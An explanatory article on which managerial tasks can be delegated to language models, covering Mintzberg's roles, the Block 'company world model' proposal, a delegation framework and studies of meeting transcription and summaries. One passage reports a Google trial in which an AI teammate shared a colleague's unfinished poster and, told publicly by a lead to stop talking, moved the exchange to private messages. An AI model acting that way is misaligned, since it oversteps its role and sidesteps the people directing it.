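# Automating managerial work with language models: which tasks can be delegated and what is lost

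## What managers do, and the proposals to automate it

Managers get results through other people. They find out how work is going, set priorities, assign tasks and judge how well people do them. Companies have used software for parts of this work since computers reached offices in the 1950s. Language models, the new tool of the 2020s, are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language. They can condense a week of project reports into a page, rank requests by urgency or draft an employee's annual review, and some companies now propose to delegate much more to them. Middle managers, who supervise others and report to a more senior manager, have the most at stake.

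### The functions of a manager

In 1916 the French industrialist Henri Fayol described management as planning, organising, coordinating and controlling, and his words stuck. Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, thought they explained very little about what a manager does on a given day. His *The Manager's Job* describes an executive who hears that a factory has burned down and advises the caller to see whether a foreign subsidiary can supply the customers for now. It is hard to say which of Fayol's four words covers that. Mintzberg based his own description on observation. As a doctoral student in the 1960s, he followed five chief executives through a working week with a stopwatch: the heads of a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a high-technology firm and a maker of consumer goods. He published the study as *The Nature of Managerial Work* in 1973.

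Mintzberg sorted what he saw into ten roles. *Mintzberg's Management Roles*, a Mind Tools guide for managers, lists three that concern people (figurehead, leader and liaison), three that concern information (monitor, disseminator and spokesperson) and four that concern decisions (entrepreneur, disturbance handler, resource allocator and negotiator). Some of the names mislead newcomers. The resource allocator assigns employees as well as money, as Toolshero's *Mintzberg Managerial Roles explained* points out, and the disturbance handler deals with quarrels as well as shortages of raw material. Seven plainer functions are easier to work with when deciding what software might take over.

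| Function | What the manager does | Nearest of Mintzberg's roles |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and passing on information | Finds out what is going on and tells those who need to know | Monitor, disseminator, spokesperson, liaison |
| Choosing what comes first | Decides which work gets time and money, and which waits | Entrepreneur, resource allocator |
| Assigning work | Decides who does what, and by when | Resource allocator |
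| Settling disputes | Mediates or rules when people want incompatible things | Disturbance handler, negotiator |
| Evaluating people | Judges someone's work, for pay, promotion or dismissal | Leader |
| Developing people | Trains, advises and encourages | Leader |
| Answering for results | Explains decisions and bears their consequences | None exactly; figurehead and spokesperson come closest |

Accountability, in the last row, is the duty of an identifiable person to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Unlike the other entries, it is not something a manager does at a particular time of day, so timing a manager's work would hardly capture it.

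Two of Mintzberg's findings bear directly on automation. *Managerial Work*, his 1971 summary of the study, describes a job of "variety, discontinuity and brevity" at an unrelenting pace, and managers who come to prefer matters that are current, specific and spoken. If that is right, a good part of what a manager knows is never written down. Mintzberg's own sample was only five people, all at the top of their organisations, although he also drew on other researchers' studies of foremen, sales managers, hospital administrators and street gang leaders. The evidence also predates email, and managers in 2026 get by chat message much of what managers in 1966 got by telephone.

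Mintzberg later grew dissatisfied with lists of what managers do, including his own. In *Rounding out the Manager's Job*, he wanted to show the whole job in one place so that people could deal with its parts together. This matters to anyone who wants to delegate one row of the table and keep the rest. A manager who settles a quarrel over deadlines also learns who is overworked, and uses that when assigning work the following week. If a language model settles the quarrels instead, the assignments may get worse.

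### What language models add to earlier software

Many companies already use software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers, which researchers call algorithmic management. Most of it needs no language model. A program that allots delivery routes, or compares each warehouse worker's parcels per hour with a target, works on numbers in fixed fields. Parcels per hour is a metric, a number that stands for the quality or quantity of someone's work.

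Most managerial information, however, is text, such as emails, chat threads, meeting notes, complaints and status reports. Earlier software could store and search this text, but a person had to read it to learn what it meant for a deadline. A language model can do that reading and write a reply. An agent is a language model with tools, such as email, a calendar or a payment card, that let it act as well as answer. A language model alone can draft a message to a late supplier, but an agent can also send it, move the installation date and pay for faster shipping.

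A company chooses a tool and, separately, how much of a task to delegate to it. There are four levels of delegation: the system drafts, recommends, decides unless a person objects, or decides alone. At every level, the system lacks unrecorded knowledge, which is what people in an organisation know but have not written down anywhere a system can read.

### The forecast of 1958

People have expected computers to thin out middle management for almost as long as offices have had them. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that by the 1980s information technology would shrink the middle ranks, leaving organisations shaped like an hourglass, and move decisions back to the top. They argued that middle managers mostly carried information between the top and the shop floor, and that machines would do this instead.

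For about twenty years, forecasts of the end of middle management looked foolish. Drucker wrote in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that few predictions had been "disproven so fast and so completely", because a boom in middle management began just as the experts were announcing its end. Then the 1980s brought mass lay-offs of managers, and by 1988 Drucker himself predicted a cut of more than 60% within a decade.

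It is harder to say whether computers caused the lay-offs. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) reviewed three decades of studies and found conflicting results. Interviews at 19 insurance companies showed computers removing levels of management. At a shoe manufacturer, new information systems cut clerical staff by 17% and raised the number of managers by more than 22%. Among 110 manufacturers in New Jersey, automation was associated with more managers and more levels of management. The paper proposed that top managers tended to use the technology to cut middle management when they controlled both computing and larger organisational decisions, and that middle managers used it to add to their own numbers when those decisions were made lower down. This explanation is plausible but has little support, since the only evidence beyond the review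 itself was a single case study, and many of the underlying studies never defined "middle manager". The conflicting results are still a reason not to predict the number of managers from the technology alone.

The research firm Gartner made a similar forecast in late 2024, as Meyer (2026) notes in *How AI-Native Companies Are Rebuilding the Management Function*. It expected AI to help a fifth of organisations remove layers of management before 2027, at the cost of over half of their middle-management posts.

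### An assistant for each manager

Current proposals differ mainly in how much managerial work they hand over to language models. The most modest gives every manager an AI assistant and keeps the organisation chart unchanged. Its tasks, according to Fortune (2026), include scheduling, summarising performance reviews, tracking project timelines and warning early that a team is in trouble. The assistant only drafts and recommends, and the manager still decides.

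Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over what is decided. A manager who approves every recommendation without reading it keeps formal authority but has given up real authority. Summaries can shift a decision less noticeably, when a manager who reads the summary decides differently than they would have after reading the source. This might be called a decision flip.

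Assistants can also change the organization chart by widening the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Fortune reports that the average span has nearly doubled since the polling company Gallup began tracking it in 2013, and that Meta has set up an applied AI engineering division with fifty employees to each manager. A company with 5,000 front-line staff and a span of eight needs 625 first-level managers, 79 above them and another 13 above those, or 717 managers in five levels. With a span of fifty, it needs 103 in three levels. But some of the seven functions take just as much time when there is less paperwork. Meeting each person for half an hour a week takes four hours for a manager of eight and twenty-five hours for a manager of fifty.

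Another objection is that assistants help individuals but leave the company much as it was. The business scholar Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, writes that a firm whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. Executives tell him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive and now encroach on the work of legal, marketing and sales. On his account, managers exist to coordinate, and faster individuals make that harder.

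### A system that coordinates the whole company

The second proposal starts from that problem. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, set it out most fully in an essay of 31 March 2026. Neither is neutral. Botha is also Block's lead independent director, as Payments Dive notes, and the essay came out weeks after Block laid off about 40% of its staff, according to *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026).

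*From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, by Dorsey and Botha, begins with the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten tents made a century of eighty, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of about 5,000. At each level a commander gathered reports from below and relayed orders from above. Dorsey and Botha see this as a way to route information when one leader can manage only perhaps three to eight people. They argue that the same structure passed through the Prussian General Staff to the American railroads, where Daniel McCallum drew the first organisation chart in the 1850s to run a line of more than 500 miles.

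The limit on how many people one manager can oversee creates a trade-off, because smaller spans require more layers of management and each layer slows information down. Companies such as Spotify, Zappos and Valve tried to escape this trade-off with looser structures. Dorsey and Botha think these experiments faltered at scale because only a hierarchy could route the information, and that AI can now do this too.

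The replacement Dorsey and Botha propose is a "company world model", a continuously updated picture of what the company is building, what is stuck, where the money and people are, and what is working. They say Block can attempt one because its staff work remotely, so decisions, discussions, code and plans already exist as records. Block would also build a model of its customers from payments it sees from both sides, through the buyer's Cash App and the seller's Square terminal. An "intelligence layer" would then combine Block's basic services to suit a particular customer. For a restaurant heading into a slow season, for example, the system would detect the pattern, put together a short-term loan with an adjusted repayment schedule and offer it before the owner asks, without a product manager having decided to build that loan. When the system lacks a service it needs, that service goes on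 the list of things to build, which automates part of the work of setting priorities.

Three roles remain for people:

- Individual contributors build and run the system. They take from the world model the context that a manager used to give them, and make the decisions about their own part of it.
- A directly responsible individual owns one problem across the company, such as the loss of merchants in a given segment, perhaps for 90 days, and can draw people from whatever teams the problem requires.
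- Player-coaches still write code or design products, and also develop the people around them.

Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle management. They would still leave people to make ethical decisions, handle situations without precedent, and make decisions where a mistake could destroy the company. They think people are also needed to perceive what the model cannot, such as trust, cultural context and "the feeling in a room". They concede that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break.

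The plan covers some of the seven functions much better than others. The model handles information, the player-coach handles development, and a named individual is accountable for solving a particular problem, which is clearer accountability than many companies have. The plan leaves out evaluation, and Dorsey and Botha do not say who decides on a raise or a dismissal. They also do not say who decides when two responsible individuals want the same three engineers in the same month. In a conventional company, a shared manager would settle that dispute. Under this plan, the system or Dorsey would have to settle it, or the two individuals would have to argue it out themselves.

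The history also supports the essay's argument less than it seems to. A centurion had ten tent leaders under him and a legion had ten cohorts, both above the essay's limit of eight, and managers in American companies have been taking on more direct reports for years. If the limit can vary that much, it depends on what managers have to do for each person, and routing information is only part of that.

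The most serious objection is that the world model has access only to what someone has recorded. Researchers who doubted the 1958 forecast made a similar point about earlier computers. In Pinsonneault and Kraemer's summary of their view, middle managers rely on information "not amenable to computerization". Language models can use much more of this information because they can process ordinary prose, but they can't use all of it. Hoeijmakers, who builds AI systems for knowledge-intensive organisations, finds in *Learning to work together with AI* (2026) that some of the relevant knowledge is in documents, some in professional experience and some in the relationships between people. A good team works partly because its members know whom to ask when something unusual happens, and few of them write that down.

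Dorsey and Botha partly answer this by leaving such perceptions to the people in direct contact with customers and events. But an engineer who senses that a merchant has lost faith in Block still has to tell a colleague three teams away. Either the engineer writes it down or someone passes it along, which used to be the middle manager's job. The loss from removing that manager may be small at a remote software firm but could be large on a hospital ward or building site, where most coordination happens aloud.

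*Beyond automation* (Neely, 2026) reports an argument by the organisation scholars Phanish Puranam, Piyush Gulati and Arianna Marchetti that the same technology can be used vertically or laterally. Vertical use gives managers better monitoring and decision support, so that each can oversee more people. Lateral use lets colleagues pass information and sort out dependencies among themselves. Both flatten the organisation, but only lateral use spreads authority. In their data on about 3,000 large American companies from 2010 to 2019, the adoption of tools such as Slack and Jira preceded a fall in managers per employee, though this is a correlation from before agents existed. Dorsey and Botha describe a lateral system, in which the model gives everyone the context to act. Yet a continuously updated record of who is doing what, and what is blocked, would be just as useful to a chief executive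 who wanted to watch 6,000 people. Neely adds that in most organisations whoever configures the agent chooses between the two uses, and this is usually a project team with a local problem to solve.

### An agent as the boss

In the fullest form of automation, an agent takes the manager's job and hires, assigns, corrects and pays the people who work for it. Paul Cheek of the MIT Sloan School of Management makes a general argument for moving in this direction. According to MIT Sloan's *'No One Works Here' urges firms to replace human bottlenecks with AI*, he holds that firms fall behind when they insist on human involvement in decisions that AI makes more efficiently. His argument is strongest for decisions with a measurable result, such as how much stock to order. It is weaker for a dismissal or a quarrel over credit, where people disagree about what an efficient decision would be. Few organisations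 have given an agent the manager's job, but one trial, Andon Market, has put an agent in charge of human staff.

Mollick describes a study that gives some idea of the difficulty. Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months, with its own account and freedom to act unprompted. It got a lot of work done, but it also posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster when somebody casually asked how the poster was coming along, and it took minor problems to senior people. When an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, it sent a private message asking for such feedback "offline". Mollick thinks models serve individuals well but have a poor grasp of rank, embarrassment and who gets to decide what.

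These problems are irritating in a teammate, but a human manager can step in. If an agent runs the team, nobody at its level can. Mollick also expects workers to wonder whether an AI colleague is loyal to them, their boss, the company or rules its developer wrote, and he suspects that influence may go to whoever works hardest at persuading it. Workers would have to ask the same about an agent that sets their shifts.

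## Deciding which tasks to hand over

A company can adopt any of these proposals in part, and choosing one task at a time is easier than deciding about a whole job. A good starting point is a list of what a manager did in an ordinary month, drawn from calendars and sent messages, since job descriptions leave a lot out. Many tasks on the list will need splitting. An annual review, for instance, involves collecting colleagues' comments, judging the year's work, writing up the judgement and discussing it with the employee. A language model might collect the comments well but judge the work badly.

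### Five questions about each task

1. Has anyone recorded the information that the task needs?
2. Does checking the result take less time than producing it?
3. Can someone undo a mistake?
4. Does the task lose value if no person does it?
5. Who will answer for the result?

Unrecorded information is easy to overlook, because a model will write a fluent answer without it. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a manager who asks a model to list a team member's achievements from emails, chats and shared files. If that person spent two months helping and encouraging a nervous new colleague every day, the list will probably omit it. Missing context also matters in less personal work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to 42% of their original length, though newer models are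 better at working out what someone wants.

Checking a model's work often takes longer than producing it. In the same test, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. GPT-5 produced the work about 90 times faster than the experts. But Patwardhan and colleagues found that the task went only 1.12 times faster once they included the review and assumed that an expert would redo every result that did not beat the expert's own. That assumption is harsh, since many of the losing results were usable. Even so, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that a perfect, instant model could make this work at most 3.7 times faster if someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

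Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat reversibility as a property of the task, noting that a draft email can be deleted but one sent to a customer can't be taken back. Even a reversible mistake can be undone only if someone notices it in time. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that in a simulation of long delegated jobs in 52 professional fields, even the best models of early 2026 damaged a quarter of a document's content on average. The errors were few but severe, and they built up silently. A manager who lets an agent maintain a staffing plan should therefore keep dated copies, even if current models do better.

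Some tasks matter partly because a person took the trouble to do them, such as thanking someone for a hard month or explaining to a candidate why someone else got the promotion. It can also matter to the people doing the work that they do it themselves. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15 of them for *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*. Participants readily delegated formatting and meeting notes but held on to work they saw as their craft, often writing. This is good evidence of what the work means to them, but not of whether readers would mind if it were delegated.

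To answer the last question, the company must name someone with enough time and knowledge to explain the result. One of the Microsoft managers delegated a newsletter to a model and still felt accountable because it went out under the manager's name. If nobody would put their name to a decision, the company should not delegate it at any level.

### From the answers to a level of delegation

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned such scales into a method for deciding which functions to automate and how far. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by what the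 user still does. At the last level, the user is an observer who can only read the logs and press an off switch.

For managerial work, the four levels from drafting to deciding alone are enough. Each unfavourable answer sets a ceiling, and the lowest ceiling applies.

| Answer | Highest suitable level |
|---|---|
| All five answers are favourable | Decides alone, with spot checks |
| Someone can undo a mistake, but only for a short time | Decides unless a person objects |
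| Nobody can fully undo a mistake | Recommends |
| Some of the information is unrecorded | Drafts |
| The value depends on a person doing it | Drafts, for that person to use |
| Checking takes as long as doing the task | None, unless errors are cheap enough for spot checks |
| Nobody will answer for the result | None |

An agent could book rooms on its own. If two employees both want to swap shifts, it could approve the swap unless the manager objects by evening. It should only recommend a ranking of next quarter's projects, since a team cannot recover three months spent on the wrong project. For annual reviews, it should go no further than a draft. These limits are a matter of judgement, and a cautious company might make some of them stricter.

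Letting the system decide unless a person objects is the least stable level of delegation, because it depends on someone paying attention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the problem of "meaningless approvals" for agents that ask permission only at risky moments. A manager who receives sixty proposed decisions a day, each with an hour to object, will read very few of them, so in practice the system will make most of them alone.

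*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, warns that organisations under pressure to produce more tend to keep raising the level of delegation. It recommends a register that lists each delegated task with its level, the reason for it and the record of errors. It also recommends treating the return of a task to a person as routine, so that nobody sees it as an admission of failure.

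### The net-hours test

A task can pass all five questions and still not be worth delegating. A simple sum gives a first estimate:

net hours saved = hours by hand − hours with the model − checking hours − (chance of an unnoticed error × hours to repair it)

Both cases below are invented.

| | Weekly status report | Dismissal recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hours by hand minus hours with the model | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 |
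| Checking hours | 0.75 | 1 |
| Chance of an unnoticed error × hours to repair it | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 | 0.02 × 400 = 8 |
| Net result | 1.35 hours gained | 7 hours lost |

An error is equally likely in the status report and the dismissal, but a wrong dismissal can take lawyers, personnel staff and recruiters ten working weeks to put right. Lijo suggests working backwards to find the repair time at which the tool stops saving time. For the status report that is 87.5 hours, which leaves a comfortable margin. For the dismissal it is 50 hours, far less than the ten weeks a mistake can take.

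The chance of an unnoticed error is hard to measure. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for being 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit: the number of cases a company must audit without finding an error is about three divided by that limit. Delegating the status report breaks even at an error rate of 8.75%, so about 34 audited cases without an error would be enough. Delegating the dismissal recommendation breaks even at 0.25%, which would take about 1,200 cases, and few companies dismiss that many people for comparable reasons.

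The best objection to the second example is that managers also make mistakes when they work alone. The calculation should compare how many errors get through with the model and without it. If a manager working alone would also recommend the wrong dismissal 2% of the time, the 8 hours cancel out and delegation saves an hour. If the manager would be wrong 3% of the time, it saves five. The loss of 7 hours therefore depends on the assumption that unaided managers never make this mistake, and few companies have measured how often they do.

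The terms of the sum also depend on each other, because less checking means more unnoticed errors. Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If, in the invented case, 15% of draft status reports contain a serious error that takes 22 minutes on average to find, checking for 45 minutes leaves about 2% of reports with an error, as in the table. Checking for 15 minutes leaves 7.6%, and the net gain falls from 1.35 hours to about 0.7, although the time saved on the manager's timesheet rises by half an hour. With no checking, the company has a net loss of half an hour per report.

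People who trust a model too much will tend to check its work too little, and so may a second model that a company uses to check it. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The experiment was small, tested one model, and specified the costs of checking and of errors in the instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about how people behave.

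### Costs outside the formula

The 400 hours in the dismissal example count only the firm's time, not the harm to the employee, who may lose an income, a career or a home. Leaving this out can reverse the answer. Suppose the wrongly dismissed person cannot afford a lawyer and leaves quietly, so that the firm loses only 20 hours to the mistake. The sum becomes 2 − 1 − 0.4, a gain of 0.6 hours, and delegation seems worthwhile even though the employee's loss has not changed. Delegation will therefore seem most worthwhile for decisions about the people least able to contest them.

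Tomašev and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing and logistics that links algorithmic management to worse jobs, stress and health risks. An employer's count of hours saved would include none of these harms, and putting a price on them would not really solve the problem, since the firm would choose the price. It is safer to let the system draft or at most recommend when a decision affects someone's job, pay or dignity, whatever the calculated benefit. Some laws also restrict fully automated dismissals.

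Delegation can also create work for someone else inside the firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check, weighing only personal effort and reward. Delegation can benefit this worker and still harm the institution, even if the worker is fully rational. Small differences in the ability to spot errors can shift people from careful checking to none. The model is theoretical, but the same could plausibly happen with managers. If only 10 of the 400 repair hours fall on the manager who used the tool, that manager will calculate a gain of 0.8 hours. The calculation should cover the whole firm, and someone other than the person who saves the time should do it.

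Nor does the sum include what a manager learns by doing the work, such as who is about to resign.

### What studies of managers' tasks found

*AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership* (Jourdan, Coblence and Tanneau, 2026), a policy paper from the business school HEC Paris, also recommends deciding task by task. It draws on 45 interviews with executives and AI specialists. Seven AI systems, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated executive tasks on how much creative and social intelligence they needed and how open they were to AI support or automation.

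The paper uses John Kotter's distinction between management, which keeps an organisation running steadily, and leadership, which changes it. It finds that compliance is the most exposed to AI, followed by performance monitoring and scheduling, and then by financial analysis. Strategy, motivation, crisis handling and developing people have low exposure. Jourdan expects a "subtraction effect", in which routine work takes up less of an executive's time and leadership more. The paper acknowledges that the boundary is loose, since developing a team is management but stays human, while AI can do much of the drafting that leaders do. The paper's checklist covers whether a task could affect employment, dignity, trust or fairness, and whether there is a process for appeal. It leaves out how much effort checking takes and whether a mistake can be reversed.

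The ratings are the weak part of the evidence. AI systems learn about work largely from what people have written, and people have long written that administration is routine and leadership is human. The seven systems may agree because they are repeating this view. Asking them to rate social intelligence alongside exposure may also have suggested the answer. Jourdan calls the results exploratory and describes AI systems as imperfect judges of their own capabilities. The interviews provide some check on the ratings. At one shipping group, for example, software now reschedules vessels and managers set the priorities. However, the interviews are not a representative sample.

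Other studies suggest that such ratings are better for ranking tasks than for measuring how much AI can do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) had eight models score the tasks in a job advertisement. The scores broadly agreed in ranking reporting as the easiest task to automate and dealing with stakeholders as the hardest, but those for reporting ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) had two Claude models rate 18,796 tasks from a US database of occupations. One model's ratings implied that 35.3% of the world's working time was at least partly delegable to agents, and the other's implied 51.4%.

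Human raters also have difficulties. A group led by one of the two researchers rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and its ratings exactly matched the models' combined rating 71% of the time. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), 52 AI experts agreed only moderately about what agents could do. All these raters judged descriptions of tasks without trying the tasks out.

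Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's results for managers partly support the HEC paper. Weighted by importance and frequency, 81.8% of managers' tasks were at least partly delegable, the highest share of nine broad occupational groups, but almost none were fully delegable. The models classified 74.0% of the weighted work as depending on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach, 51.6% as depending on personal trust and 35.5% as needing a person to perform or sign it. Those obstacles correspond closely to the questions about recorded information, human value and accountability. But the high share of partly delegable tasks also suggests that whether a task is routine management or leadership matters less than whether a model would help with it or finish it.

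Managers' use of the tools suggests the same conclusion. Most of the people managers who described their AI use to Ulloa and colleagues used it somewhere in performance reviews, which are among a manager's most sensitive tasks. They used it to find patterns in colleagues' feedback, check their own bias or soften the wording, but made the judgements themselves.

The subtraction effect has less support. De Souza Santos, Magalhaes and Santos (2026), in *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation*, questioned ten project managers at one large software organisation in January 2026. The managers reported more time spent on review, less predictable schedules, and progress that was harder to follow because part of the work now happened in private exchanges between a developer and a model. This is weak evidence, since the sample was ten volunteers from one organisation, and they were describing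 teams that used AI for code and tests rather than managers who delegated their own work to it. Still, a company that plans to use the hours saved for coaching should first find out whether its managers are now spending them on review.

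## Summarising reports and meetings

A manager of eight people may receive eight status reports, the notes of a dozen meetings and several hundred messages in an ordinary week. Condensing them is an easy task to delegate, and the product managers in the Microsoft survey readily delegated their meeting notes. Although a briefing makes no decisions, a manager who acts on it works only with the information the model kept.

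To summarise a meeting, software first transcribes the audio and identifies who said what. Written reports don't need this stage. A language model then selects what to keep and writes it up within a length limit. In a larger organisation, another model may condense a dozen such summaries into one for somebody more senior. Later steps rarely recover information lost in earlier ones.

### From a recording to a record

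Engineers usually judge transcription by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Every word counts equally, so mishearing "the" raises the rate as much as mishearing a delivery date.

To identify who spoke, the software first groups stretches of speech that seem to come from the same voice and labels them speaker 1, speaker 2 and so on, a step called diarisation. It then compares each group with stored voiceprints (numerical descriptions of people's voices) and replaces the labels with names. If no voiceprint is close enough, it stores a new one or leaves the speaker unknown.

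When people talk over each other, software has more trouble identifying who is speaking, both in that meeting and in later ones. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, tested transcription systems on 129 recorded office meetings in which about 30% of the speech overlapped. A voiceprint made while two people were talking can cause the software to match voices to the wrong people in later meetings. Sometimes the software splits one person into two, and half of what that person promised is missing from their history. Sometimes it merges two people and records one person's promises as the other's. Vispute and colleagues consider a misattributed word worse than a missing one, since it can attach a commitment to the wrong person.

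The usual score doesn't count these mistakes because it matches labels to people afresh for each meeting, so a system that calls Ana speaker 1 on Monday and speaker 3 on Tuesday is not penalised. When Vispute and colleagues used a single matching for the whole set of meetings, the ranking of the commercial systems changed. The best system, which was the researchers' own, averaged about 47 errors per 100 words, and the next best about 55. These averages include noisy recordings and dinner parties captured by a single distant microphone, so an ordinary video call should go much better, but they are still a reason for caution about a recorder left in the middle of a conference table.

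Most managers care more about the list of who agreed to do what than about the transcript. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often meeting software assigns a task to the right person, using 238 simulated meetings at 15 invented organisations. A language model wrote the staff lists, projects, emails, slides and conversations, and speech software voiced the conversations. Because everything came from one hidden plan, the researchers knew who had taken on each task.

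| What the system had to work with | OpenAI models: right person | Google models: right person |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Also its own notes on earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| Also emails, slides, staff names and voice samples | 69.0% | 63.0% |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the researchers gave the OpenAI models credit for partly correct names and required an exact match from the Google models. Both columns show the same jump in the last row. A system with only the audio has to guess names from what people call each other. In one case it gave a task to "Bevan", then to "Devin" after reading its own notes on earlier meetings, and to the right person, Devon Ashby, when it had the workplace documents. The notes barely helped, presumably because they contained the same wrong guesses.

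The documents also helped with numbers and technical terms. The OpenAI models recovered 68.0% of numbers and dates from audio alone and 88.3% with the documents. They could also correct "PAX eight" to pacs.008, the name of a standard payment message. Their word error rate fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%, so a buyer who compared products by that figure would have missed most of the improvement. The Google models already recovered 96.0% of the numbers without the documents.

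Porada and colleagues work for Otter.ai, which sells meeting notes, so they have a commercial interest in their finding that such software does better with access to a company's emails. The meetings were also synthetic, although people asked to pick the artificial excerpt from a pair were right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On eight real meetings, the researchers found a gain of 0.13 on a five-point scale of faithfulness, which is consistent with the main finding but too little evidence to confirm it. Even with every document available, the software assigned about a third of the tasks to the wrong person. The simplest remedy is for the software to ask each person named to confirm the task before adding it to anyone's list.

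### Choosing what to keep

With a good transcript, the remaining errors come from the language model. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, looked for them at Microsoft, which sells a meeting assistant of its own. Their system put questions about 20 meeting transcripts to three assistants, learned which kinds of question produced bad answers and asked more of those. It sorted the failures into eight types, and three made up over 60% of the total:

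- Overconfident paraphrase (27.3%), as when "we could probably ship in May" becomes "the team will ship in May".
- Unjustified quantification (16.9%), as when "a few customers complained" becomes "most customers complained".
- Attribution to the wrong speaker (16.0%).

The examples are invented, but most managers will have seen similar ones in minutes written by people. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three assistants, had its own tendency to include action items that nobody had agreed to.

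GPT-5.2 gave a bad answer to 5.2% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest assistant, to 15.3%. These rates overstate how often the assistants fail in daily use, because the system searched for failures. On five transcripts, it found 2.5 times as many failures as random questions did. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.0% of questions about product design meetings, where people interrupt and change the subject, and on 3.4% of those about parliamentary sessions, where they take turns. Most company meetings are more like the design meetings. The failure rate fell steadily as the models became more capable, so newer ones should do better, but 11.8% of the failures recurred in all five models that the researchers later tried.

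*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human summaries were still more informative and more faithful than those of language models once evaluators set fluency aside. The models' errors were most common in claims that required reasoning beyond the source text. A busy manager can't easily set fluency aside, and the flaws in a well-written briefing are hard to spot.

### Accurate sentences and different decisions

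A briefing can also mislead when nothing in it is false. Suppose a report states that a pilot of new software cut the time to handle a claim by 12%, but that the whole gain came from one of three offices, which had taken on two extra clerks that month. A summary with room for one fact will keep the 12%. A manager who reads only the summary will probably buy the software for every office, which they probably wouldn't do after reading in the full report that the extra clerks could explain the gain.

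This is a decision flip. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often it happens with financial documents. The study used the management discussion sections of 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, where executives answer investors' questions. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. A language model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length.

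Two small language models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then stood in for the decision-maker. Each read a text and gave the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5% in the next quarter, stay within 5% or gain more than 5%. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings and treated the most likely outcome as the decision. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for a filing and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for its summary, the decision changed from "little change" to "gain", which counts as a flip. They also measured the shift in probabilities as half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2.

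Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some decisions would change even without a summary. To measure this, the researchers had the same models reread the full documents. The first row of the table shows how often the decision changed.

| How the reader got the information | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the full document | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Summary of the 20 most important facts | 31.5% | 24.9% |
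| Summary of each part, joined together | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary that had to keep the context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Better of two such summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

A plain summary changed the decision in nearly a third of the filings, more than four times as often as rereading did. It moved the probabilities by 0.153 on average, compared with 0.050 for rereading. Four summarising models, given the same documents, led to the same decision only about 75% of the time, and some made readers more optimistic while others made them more pessimistic. A company that switches models may therefore change its managers' decisions unintentionally. Longer summaries, of up to 40 bullet points, kept the probabilities closer to the original but still changed decisions much more often than rereading did.

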